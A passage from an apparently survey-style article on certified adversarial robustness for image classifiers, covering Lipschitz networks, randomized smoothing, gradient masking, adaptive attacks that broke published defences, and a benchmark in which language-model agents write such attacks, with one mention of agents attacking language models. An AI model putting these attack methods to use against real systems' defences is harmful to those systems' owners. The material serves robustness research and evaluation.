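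A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it is inaccurate. A common algorithm for the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates L and overstates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a program that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than that figure allowed. They also point out that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic to save computation, so its guarantees depend on rounding throughout training as well as in the final calculation.

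### Randomized smoothing

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), obtained guarantees without restricting the network's layers. Given any classifier f, they define a new one, g, that adds random noise to an image and chooses the class that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c.

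The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ at every value. If the most common class has probability p_A and the next has probability p_B, the answer of g cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

The guarantee works because the noise is much larger than the perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28. Adding a perturbation δ shifts the cloud of noisy images by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, f has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Even then, the cloud has to move 1.28 standard deviations before the winning class's share of the noisy images falls from 90% to 50%, which takes a perturbation of length 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64.

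Smoothing is thus another way to control a Lipschitz constant, using averaging over noise instead of orthogonal layers. If p is the probability of a class under noise, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any network.

Researchers cannot calculate p_A exactly, so they estimate it by sampling. They typically classify 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the winning class and 10,000 more to estimate its probability, accepting a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set this way takes about 100 million classifications, so they usually test a small sample. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for instance, uses 500 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% error rate is too high for security-critical uses.

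The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies receive the same label, a standard statistical bound gives a p_A of at least 0.9993, which certifies a radius of about 3.2σ. Ten times as many samples would increase the radius only to about 3.8σ. A larger radius therefore needs stronger noise, which makes the picture harder to recognise.

### Cleaning up the noise

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so early smoothing methods needed specially trained ones. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), instead put a diffusion model in front of an existing classifier to remove the noise from each copy in one step. The proof still applies because f can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. For ImageNet, they used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier that was 88.6%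 accurate on clean photographs.

But the denoiser does not recover the original image exactly. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that its output is

x + σ · (true noise − estimated noise),

so errors in estimating the noise matter more as σ grows. They trained the classifier to cope with these errors. For each training image they drew random noise, adjusted it in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss after denoising, and trained on the result. This is adversarial training in which the attacker controls the noise. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 59% to 64%, compared with training on ordinary denoised images.

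Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation required. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a network to denoise and classify in a single prediction. They report certifying 5.3% more ImageNet images on average than earlier diffusion-based methods, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that taking a vote among five denoised versions of an image, instead of using one, increased certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images.

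### Why the guarantees are weak for changes at every pixel

Smoothing guarantees that the answer will not change within a Euclidean distance of the image, whereas most attack tests limit the change to each value. A change of ε at each of n values has length ε√n, so a radius R covers per-value (ℓ∞) changes only up to R/√n, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. A radius of 1 covers 4.6 brightness levels on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.66 levels on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4 levels would take a radius of 6.1. Guaranteeing that radius with 10,000 samples would take noise with a standard deviation of nearly twice the full brightness range.

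A different kind of noise would not help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied a wide class of noise that varies independently from one value to the next. They proved that, for p > 2, the largest ℓp radius anyone can certify shrinks at least as fast as

1 / n^(1/2 − 1/p).

For the ℓ∞ norm, the rate is 1/√n, the same as for Gaussian noise. Noise spread evenly within an ℓ∞ limit gives an even worse rate, though it might seem better suited to the task.

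These rates apply when the noise strength stays fixed. Cohen and colleagues suggested that larger images could tolerate stronger noise. In the simplest case, where every pixel becomes four identical copies, a classifier can average the copies and halve the noise. It can then tolerate twice the σ, which doubles R and exactly offsets the doubling of √n. Real photographs gain fine detail as they get larger, and stronger noise hides that detail, so the increase in R probably offsets only part of the growth in √n.

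*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a similar problem for Euclidean distance, citing an upper limit on the radius that contains a factor of 5/√n. But that factor multiplies the typical length of the noise, which is about σ√n for Gaussian noise, so the limit is about 5σ at any image size. Researchers can certify a radius of 3.2σ with 10,000 samples, which is already below this limit.

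### Certified accuracies

Lai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues report the best recent results for Lipschitz networks. The table compares these with results for Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothed classifiers. In the last column, the ℓ2 radius follows each figure. The radii 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, rounded.

| Images | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (radius) |
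|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lai and colleagues, Lipschitz | 87.2% | 78.3% (0.14), 67.4% (0.28), 54.5% (0.42) |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz | 92.7% | 81.7% (0.14), 68.6% (0.28), 55.8% (0.42) |
| CIFAR-10 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing | 75.2% | 69.6% (0.25), 62.8% (0.5), 46.6% (1.0) |
| ImageNet | Lai and colleagues, Lipschitz | 52.3% | 40.7% (0.14), 30.3% (0.28), 21.6% (0.42) |
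| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues, trained for a small radius | 57.0% | 41.2% (0.14) |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues, trained for a large radius | 41.0% | 22.4% (1.0) |
| ImageNet | Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing | 79% | 74% (0.5), 64% (1.0), 56% (1.5) |

With stronger noise, Hedayatnia and colleagues also certified 29% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 3, with a clean accuracy of 68%.

On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz networks are more accurate on clean images and do well at small radii. Smoothing is better at larger radii, and certifies more images at 0.5 than LipNeXt does at 0.42. On ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead even at a radius of 1. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so chance could move their figures by up to about nine points, but smoothing leads LipNeXt by more than 40. The CIFAR-10 row may understate what smoothing can do, because Hedayatnia and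 colleagues used a fairly small ResNet-110 as the classifier, while Carlini and colleagues had also tried a vision transformer pretrained on a larger collection.

None of these methods comes close to certifying the robustness that adversarial training appears to achieve. Covering an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10 requires a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Hedayatnia and colleagues reach 46.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, so their accuracy at 1.74 must be lower, whereas the best adversarially trained networks are almost 74% accurate under AutoAttack at the 8-level budget.

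### Expressiveness, optimisation or data

Some of this gap may arise because the proofs underestimate robustness. The certificate assumes that the margin falls at the fastest rate L allows, in a straight line from the image to the boundary. Wherever it falls more slowly, the true distance to the boundary is larger than the certified radius. But this underestimate does not explain why Lipschitz networks also lose accuracy on clean images.

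*LiST* blames a lack of expressiveness, suggesting that a rigid limit on the Lipschitz constant often prevents a network from producing large margins. In principle, a constant of 1 leaves plenty of room. Suppose two classes, A and B, are always at least 2r apart. The score

s(x) = ½ · (distance from x to B − distance from x to A)

has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and certifies every image in both classes at radius r. A distance of 0.14 is less than one brightness level per value, and photographs of different objects usually differ by far more than that.

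Brau and colleagues report that networks with sorting activations can approximate any function with a given Lipschitz constant, at least when the networks have one output. Murari and colleagues proved a similar result in 2025 for ReLU networks with residual connections. But the proof for sorting networks uses the ℓ∞ norm instead of Euclidean length, and nobody knows whether either result extends to networks with many outputs. Neither result gives the required network size.

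Lai and colleagues instead argue from capacity, meaning a network's ability to fit random labels. They show that capacity is at most proportional to L, and that a network with low capacity cannot achieve a low margin loss on its training data if it makes many errors on new data. This explains why demanding ever larger margins on every image is futile, and it led them to their new loss. However, the argument takes the error rate on new data as given, so it does not show that a small L causes the errors.

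Smoothing provides the best evidence that the Lipschitz limit itself does not prevent high accuracy. Smoothed classifiers obey such a limit too, yet they certify 64% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1. Functions this smooth and accurate therefore exist, but they are hard to build from layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Limiting every layer is stricter than limiting the whole network because it excludes networks in which one layer stretches a signal and a later layer shrinks it again.

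Size and optimisation matter. On ImageNet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters had a clean accuracy of 18.8% and a certified accuracy of 14.2% at a radius of 1. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters and the same limit on its Lipschitz constant, reached 41.0% and 22.4%. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% by quadrupling the width of their network, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers beyond 32 helped much less. These gains fit Bubeck and Sellke's law that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it.

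Extra training data helps most on CIFAR-10. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their network without adding images, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding synthetic images to the larger network's training set raised certified accuracy to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues cite an experiment in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so further gains soon require very large amounts of data. On ImageNet, two million synthetic images raised the clean accuracy of Lai and colleagues' network, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14, by only about three points each.

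The ImageNet comparison between LipNeXt and smoothing does not show whether the difference comes from architecture or data. Hedayatnia and colleagues started from a pretrained classifier and a large pretrained diffusion model, while LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet alone. Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work. If such training brought LipNeXt close to the smoothed classifiers, it would suggest that the main problem was too little data, while a large remaining gap would suggest a problem with the layers or the way they are trained.

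## Have brain-inspired and generative designs held up under attack?

A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius. Designs that imitate the brain, or that classify an image by trying to generate it, mostly lack certificates. The evidence for their robustness is that particular attacks failed, but an attack can fail because the network is robust or because the search missed a perturbation that would have worked.

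### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

In Croce and Hein's example of gradient masking, the network's scores were so large that the gradient rounded to zero. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that masking was also common in defences with unusual designs. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year that were claimed, without proof, to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of masking that comes from the way a defence works.

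*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes how this happens. Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. The attacker can run that step normally but use a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. Other defences change the image or the network at random, so that every run gives a different gradient. The attacker can then average over many runs,

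g = (1/m) Σ ∇ₓ L(θ, Tᵣ(x), y), summed over runs r = 1 to m,

where Tᵣ is the random change made on run r. This method is called expectation over transformation, or EoT. A defence can also run a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next run. The gradient is then a long product that may vanish or explode. If each of 50 runs halves it, it ends up about 10¹⁵ times smaller, and the attacker needs a shorter calculation that gives a similar result.

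Several signs suggest masking. One is the failure of an attack with no size limit, which should always succeed because the attacker can replace the whole picture. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on voting, an attack that could change every pixel value over its full range still left one network with 16% accuracy. Another strong sign, described in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), is that attacks without access to the network succeed where attacks with full access fail. It is also suspicious if a single-step attack does more damage than a many-step one, if random noise finds errors that gradient attacks missed, or if allowing larger changes doesn't help the attacker.

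These five signs became a standard checklist, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass it and still mask its gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong gradient masking even in fully differentiable networks.

A better test is an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences, even though the defences' designers had generally tried adaptive attacks themselves. By 2025, later analysis had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences were ineffective.

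One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, imitates competition between neurons. In each layer it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. On RobustBench, a CIFAR-10 network with this activation is 79.28% accurate on clean images and 18.50% accurate under AutoAttack. Running one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks again, along with 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack, reduced the accuracy under attack to 7.40%.

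Tramèr and colleagues estimated the slope by averaging the network's scores over many slightly altered images. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the activation to 0.16%, whereas ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18s reach up to 55.54% on RobustBench. The activation seems to have undermined the adversarial training too, probably by hiding the gradients used by the attacks during training.

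### Can AI agents run these tests?

Adaptive attacks take experts time to design, and many defences are never tested against one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write these attacks. It contains 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, then writes and runs an attack. The attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

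Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single agent, broke 11 of the 51 published defences. It got 31 to run in a form it could attack, computed gradients for 22 and made FGSM work on 13. Once the code ran, the usual obstacle was a step without a derivative. In one case the agent used the sum of the input pixels as a made-up gradient for such a step. When a defence had gradients that did not help the attack, the agent never found the remedy. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have.

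In the final version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues pooled several agents and broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Newer agents may do much better. As of March 2026, Carlini's logs of the runs, published in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, included no attacking model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents such as Claude Code devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, but it did not test them on image classifiers.

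### Capsule networks

An ordinary unit outputs one number. A capsule, as Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton designed it in 2017, is a group of units that outputs a vector. The vector's length represents how likely it is that some part or object is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and tilt. Each lower capsule i multiplies its vector uᵢ by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ to predict the output of each higher capsule j. The higher capsule adds up these predictions, or votes, and rescales the sum so that its length stays below 1:

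sⱼ = Σ cᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ uᵢ, summed over i, and vⱼ = ‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²) · sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖.

Over a few rounds, the network increases the weights cᵢⱼ of votes that agree with the result. Suppose all the weights are 1. Three votes of length 1 that point the same way add up to length 3, which gives an output of length 0.9. If the votes mostly cancel and their sum has length 0.5, the output has length 0.2.

A capsule for faces should therefore respond only if the votes from the eyes, nose and mouth indicate the same position and tilt for the face. To fool it, a faint pattern across the image would have to shift many votes consistently. Random noise is unlikely to do this, but an attacker can use the gradient to find a pattern that does, just as an attacker can align the contributions to a linear score.

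In 2018 Hinton, Sabour and Frosst reported that a later version of the capsule network was much harder to fool with gradient attacks than a convolutional network on smallNORB, a collection of photographs of toys. However, the capsule network was not noticeably better at resisting perturbations made for another network, so its gradients may simply have been harder for an attacker to use. In 2019 Felix Michels and colleagues found that they could fool capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones.

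A capsule network can also reconstruct its input from the winning capsule, so a defender can reject images that don't match their reconstructions. In 2021 Jindong Gu and colleagues attacked the votes directly, which saved the computation needed for repeated reweighting. The attack was no less effective, and a version of it also got past the reconstruction check.

### A model of the visual cortex as the first stage

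Universal patterns suggest that some of the sensitivity begins in a network's early layers. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced these layers with a fixed model of primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Their VOneNet starts with filters that look like small striped blobs, with sizes and orientations based on measurements of neurons in primates. It then applies functions that imitate two types of neuron and adds random noise that grows with activity, as in the brain. Training changes only the layers after this stage.

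Fixed filters cannot adapt to faint patterns that happen to predict labels in the training set, so the design should pass on less of what an attacker exploits. But the stripes of Gabor noise excite these same filters, so it isn't clear that the filters should help by themselves.

On ImageNet, VOneNets kept more of their accuracy under PGD than the networks they were built from, even when the attacker averaged gradients over the noise. The perturbations were limited to about one brightness level or less, compared with the usual four. Much of the gain depended on the noise. Randomized smoothing shows that noise can stabilise a classifier of any design, so some of the benefit might carry over to networks without cortical filters. The experiment is still useful evidence for a brain-like component because it used full-size photographs and compared otherwise similar networks.

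### Foveation and feedback

A network can imitate the eye's sharp centre of gaze by sampling an image densely around one point and sparsely elsewhere. In 2015 Yan Luo and colleagues applied networks to a region of an image instead of the whole, and found that perturbations made for the whole image lost much of their effect. Moving or rescaling the picture disturbs the alignment between a perturbation and the network's weights. But an attacker who knows about the change can restore the alignment by computing the gradient through the crop. If the point of gaze is random, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EoT) to find a perturbation that works on average over many points.

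In 2020, Manish Reddy Vuyyuru, Andrzej Banburski and colleagues tested two such mechanisms, retina-like sampling and receptive fields of several sizes. Both made networks more robust to small perturbations, but larger ones remained a problem. The result is plausible. The researchers checked for masked gradients, though such checks can miss some masking, as Popovic and colleagues found with noisy networks.

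Borji suspects that feedback is the most important mechanism. In 2020 Yujia Huang and colleagues added a generative path to a convolutional network, so that later layers predict what earlier layers should contain. The network alternates between classifying the image and correcting its internal activity until the two agree. A faint perturbation that suggests "cat" should then conflict with a prediction based on the rest of the picture. The researchers reported better robustness on small images, including those in CIFAR-10.

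Repeated correction also makes the gradient pass through the same layers many times, which is a textbook cause of masking. Testers therefore have to attack the network's final answer, its first answer and simplified versions of the loop. In 2022 Francesco Croce and colleagues ran tests of this kind on nine related defences, which optimise the image or the network each time they classify something. None improved significantly on ordinary fixed defences, and some weakened the network they were meant to protect. Those defences don't model cortical feedback, so the results don't rule feedback out, but they do mean that a gain from repeated computation needs especially careful testing.

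### Several resolutions and many layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined several of these ideas and claimed robustness close to the CIFAR-10 record without adversarial training. Their design is inspired by the constant movement of the eyes, which lets the brain see an object many times at different sharpness. Their network receives each CIFAR photograph at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, with the smaller copies enlarged to full size and stacked on the original, so the input has 12 channels instead of 3. Each copy also gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels and small changes in contrast and colour.

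A perturbation now has to work at every resolution. If shrinking averages the pixels, each value in the smallest copy is the average of 64 values in the original, so a change with random signs typically becomes eight times weaker. But averaging barely weakens a perturbation that varies slowly across the picture, and such low-frequency perturbations can also fool networks.

The design also uses predictions from inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a linear classifier to each layer of a ResNet-152. Attacks on the final answer mostly changed the predictions of the last few layers. When an attack made the whole network classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on the middle layers still predicted a dog. Attacks on early or middle layers also mainly affected nearby layers. However, each attack targeted only one layer, so these results don't rule out a perturbation that fools all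 the layers at once.

To combine the predictions, Fort and Lakshminarayanan introduced a rule called CrossMax. An average is easy to corrupt with one extreme score. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores, then subtracts from each class the highest value that any layer now gives it. Finally it takes the median for each class, or the third-highest value when it combines layers of one network. Suppose an attacker has pushed the third of three layers strongly towards "dog":

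| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 3 (attacked) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| CrossMax, using the median | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The average gives "dog", while CrossMax still gives "cat". Fort and Lakshminarayanan also note that which layer determines a class's score changes as the attacker tries to raise that score. They meant this as protection, but it also makes the gradient unreliable for finding attacks.

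Their figures for the share of attacked images classified correctly, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels, come from the version of AutoAttack for random classifiers:

| Version of the ResNet-152 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With CrossMax over its layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |

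The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, so chance alone could move the 71.9% by about eight points. The CIFAR-100 result for the three combined networks also depends on how errors are counted. Accuracy was down to 37.3% after the second attack, but the headline figure is 48.2%, apparently because a random classifier can get an image wrong during the attack and right when it is given the same image again. The higher figure is a fair estimate of average accuracy, but an attacker who can submit an image several times would succeed more often than it suggests.

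When the researchers attacked the design without limiting the size of the perturbation, the resulting images looked like the target class to people. They took this as a sign of real robustness, since adversarially trained networks often behave the same way. They hypothesized that networks with such interpretable perturbations will be robust.

### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the design with the released code and found severe masking. The loss surface around an image was full of sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the randomness. They also replaced the network's last layer with one that guaranteed an adversarial example near every image. The original attack found these examples only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the claim of robustness.

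They then improved the attack one step at a time. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images with a budget of 8 levels:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

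The biggest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues attacked a copy of the network that used a plain average instead, then tested the resulting images on the real network. These images worked better than ones made with the real network's own gradients, so CrossMax was mainly hindering the search for adversarial images rather than making the network robust. All the attack techniques already existed, and Zhang and colleagues blame the original robustness claim on poor testing.

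The report's first version, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, had a bug in its attack. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each budget from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the perturbations could be ten times too large. Fort found the error, and the table gives the corrected results. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

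The design may provide a little robustness, since it keeps about 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, whereas an ordinarily trained network keeps none. That figure comes from only 100 images, so it is uncertain by about six points, and a stronger attack could still lower it. The re-evaluation did not cover the three combined networks or the adversarially trained version, whose code was not public. But both use CrossMax, so their higher scores under AutoAttack are weak evidence.

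Clear, recognisable perturbations did not guarantee robustness either. Zhang and colleagues compare the design with ME-Net, an earlier defence that reconstructs parts of an image. ME-Net also had interpretable perturbations, but its robustness under adaptive attack was low.

In his thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) tested the same design on CIFAR-10 and concluded that it isn't highly robust without adversarial training. Without what he calls natural training, FGSM reduced accuracy to around 25% and PGD to nearly zero, while with it the network lost only a little accuracy. But natural training combines adversarial training with shuffled resolutions and random noise, which was also part of the original design, so the main comparison doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed by itself.

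Jabary's attacks worked much better against particular layers than against the whole ensemble. He saw this as a strength of the ensemble, but CrossMax could produce the same pattern by masking its gradients. The small losses with natural training may therefore also be underestimates, since he did not use the attack on an averaged copy that worked so well for Zhang and colleagues.

### Classifying by generating

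The designs discussed so far all compute a label from an image. A generative classifier instead estimates how likely each class would be to produce that image. This ought to make faint perturbations less effective, because the classifier has to account for every pixel and cannot rely on a few fragile cues.

In 2018 Lukas Schott and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each of the ten MNIST digits. To classify an image, their program searches each model for the closest picture it can produce, with a penalty for unlikely pictures, and chooses the class that fits best. Without the penalty, a guarantee follows from simple geometry. Let d₁ be the distance from the image to the closest picture of the winning class, and d₂ the distance for the next-best class. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε changes each distance by at most ε, so the answer cannot change while

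ε < (d₂ − d₁) / 2.

If the distances are 3 and 5, no perturbation shorter than 1 can succeed. Schott and colleagues derived a similar bound for their full method. Their bound depends on finding the closest image that each class can produce, but the program finds it only approximately. If the search misses a good match for the second class, it overestimates d₂ and therefore the bound. A Euclidean bound also gives little protection under the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 per pixel, which allows a perturbation of length 8.4.

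The classifier nonetheless resisted many kinds of attack on MNIST, and the digits that did fool it often looked ambiguous to people as well. In 2019 Ethan Fetaya and colleagues trained generative classifiers that were robust on MNIST, but found that robustness "completely breaks down" on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. A generative model of a photograph has to account for the grass and sky as well as the animal, so the difference between "cat" and "dog" may affect only a tiny part of its score. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated was also a generative classifier.

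Diffusion models describe photographs far better than the models of 2018. To use one as a classifier, a program adds noise to the image and asks the model to predict that noise, assuming each class in turn. The class that gives the smallest error wins:

score(c) = − average over noise z and strength t of ‖z − predicted noise(xₜ, t, c)‖²,

where xₜ is the noisy image. In 2023 Huanran Chen, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues reported that a classifier of this kind was more robust on CIFAR-10 than the best adversarially trained networks of the time, even under attacks adapted to it. In later work they also proved guarantees for diffusion classifiers. This makes them the most promising generative design for small photographs.

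With 100 samples of noise per class, classifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 1,000 runs of a large network, and classifying an ImageNet photograph takes 100,000. Shortcuts can reduce this, but each PGD step has to repeat the calculation and also compute its gradient. This much computation limits both the attacker's search and the defender's use of the classifier, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness here than for an ordinary network.

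### Purification by diffusion

A diffusion model can also clean an image before an ordinary classifier processes it. In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which adds enough noise to mask the perturbation and then removes the noise in many small steps. The result should be a natural image with the same content. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much may change the object in the image. DiffPure is a preprocessing step, so it isn't a fundamental change of architecture.

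DiffPure did well under AutoAttack, but it combines randomness with a long chain of computation, so its gradients are hard to obtain. Storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used an approximate method that avoids this. In 2023 Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim computed gradients through the purification steps more directly and averaged them over the noise. Under this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell far below the original claim and below the accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks.

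In *DiffBreak* (2025), Andre Kassis, Urs Hengartner and Yaoliang Yu found errors in the gradients that earlier evaluations had used. They also objected to judging each image by a single random purification, because an attacker can submit the same image again. Once they corrected both problems, the defence failed. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored some robustness, but they then found image-wide perturbations that defeated the vote too. They argue that the attack acts on the diffusion model itself, steering it towards a clean-looking picture of the wrong class. Adding a generative model in front of a classifier may therefore give the attacker another network to exploit.

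This doesn't undermine the certificates that use diffusion models to remove noise, because their proof holds however the denoiser behaves.

### Which gains survived

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 levels, the best-tested alternatives keep little of the robustness their designers claimed. The multi-resolution ensemble has about 11% accuracy under attack and k-winners-take-all has 7.4%, compared with 44% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network and almost 74% for the top model on RobustBench. Capsules showed no lasting advantage. The fixed cortical stage and retina-like sampling kept some benefit on larger photographs, but only against very small perturbations. A mathematical argument supports Schott and colleagues' classifier, but only on handwritten digits.

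The robustness of feedback and diffusion classifiers is less settled. The main results for both come from small images, and the computation these classifiers require has discouraged the long adaptive attacks that exposed weaknesses in other designs. Nobody has shown that either is robust on ImageNet at the usual budget of 4 levels without adversarial training.

Independent testing covers only part of the published work. For their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues identified 211 sufficiently different papers that proposed a defence and came with public code. After spending a few hours on each, they could reproduce only 46. Most of the failures were due to outdated software and missing instructions. There may be a robust design among the rest, but testing them will often require repairing the code first.
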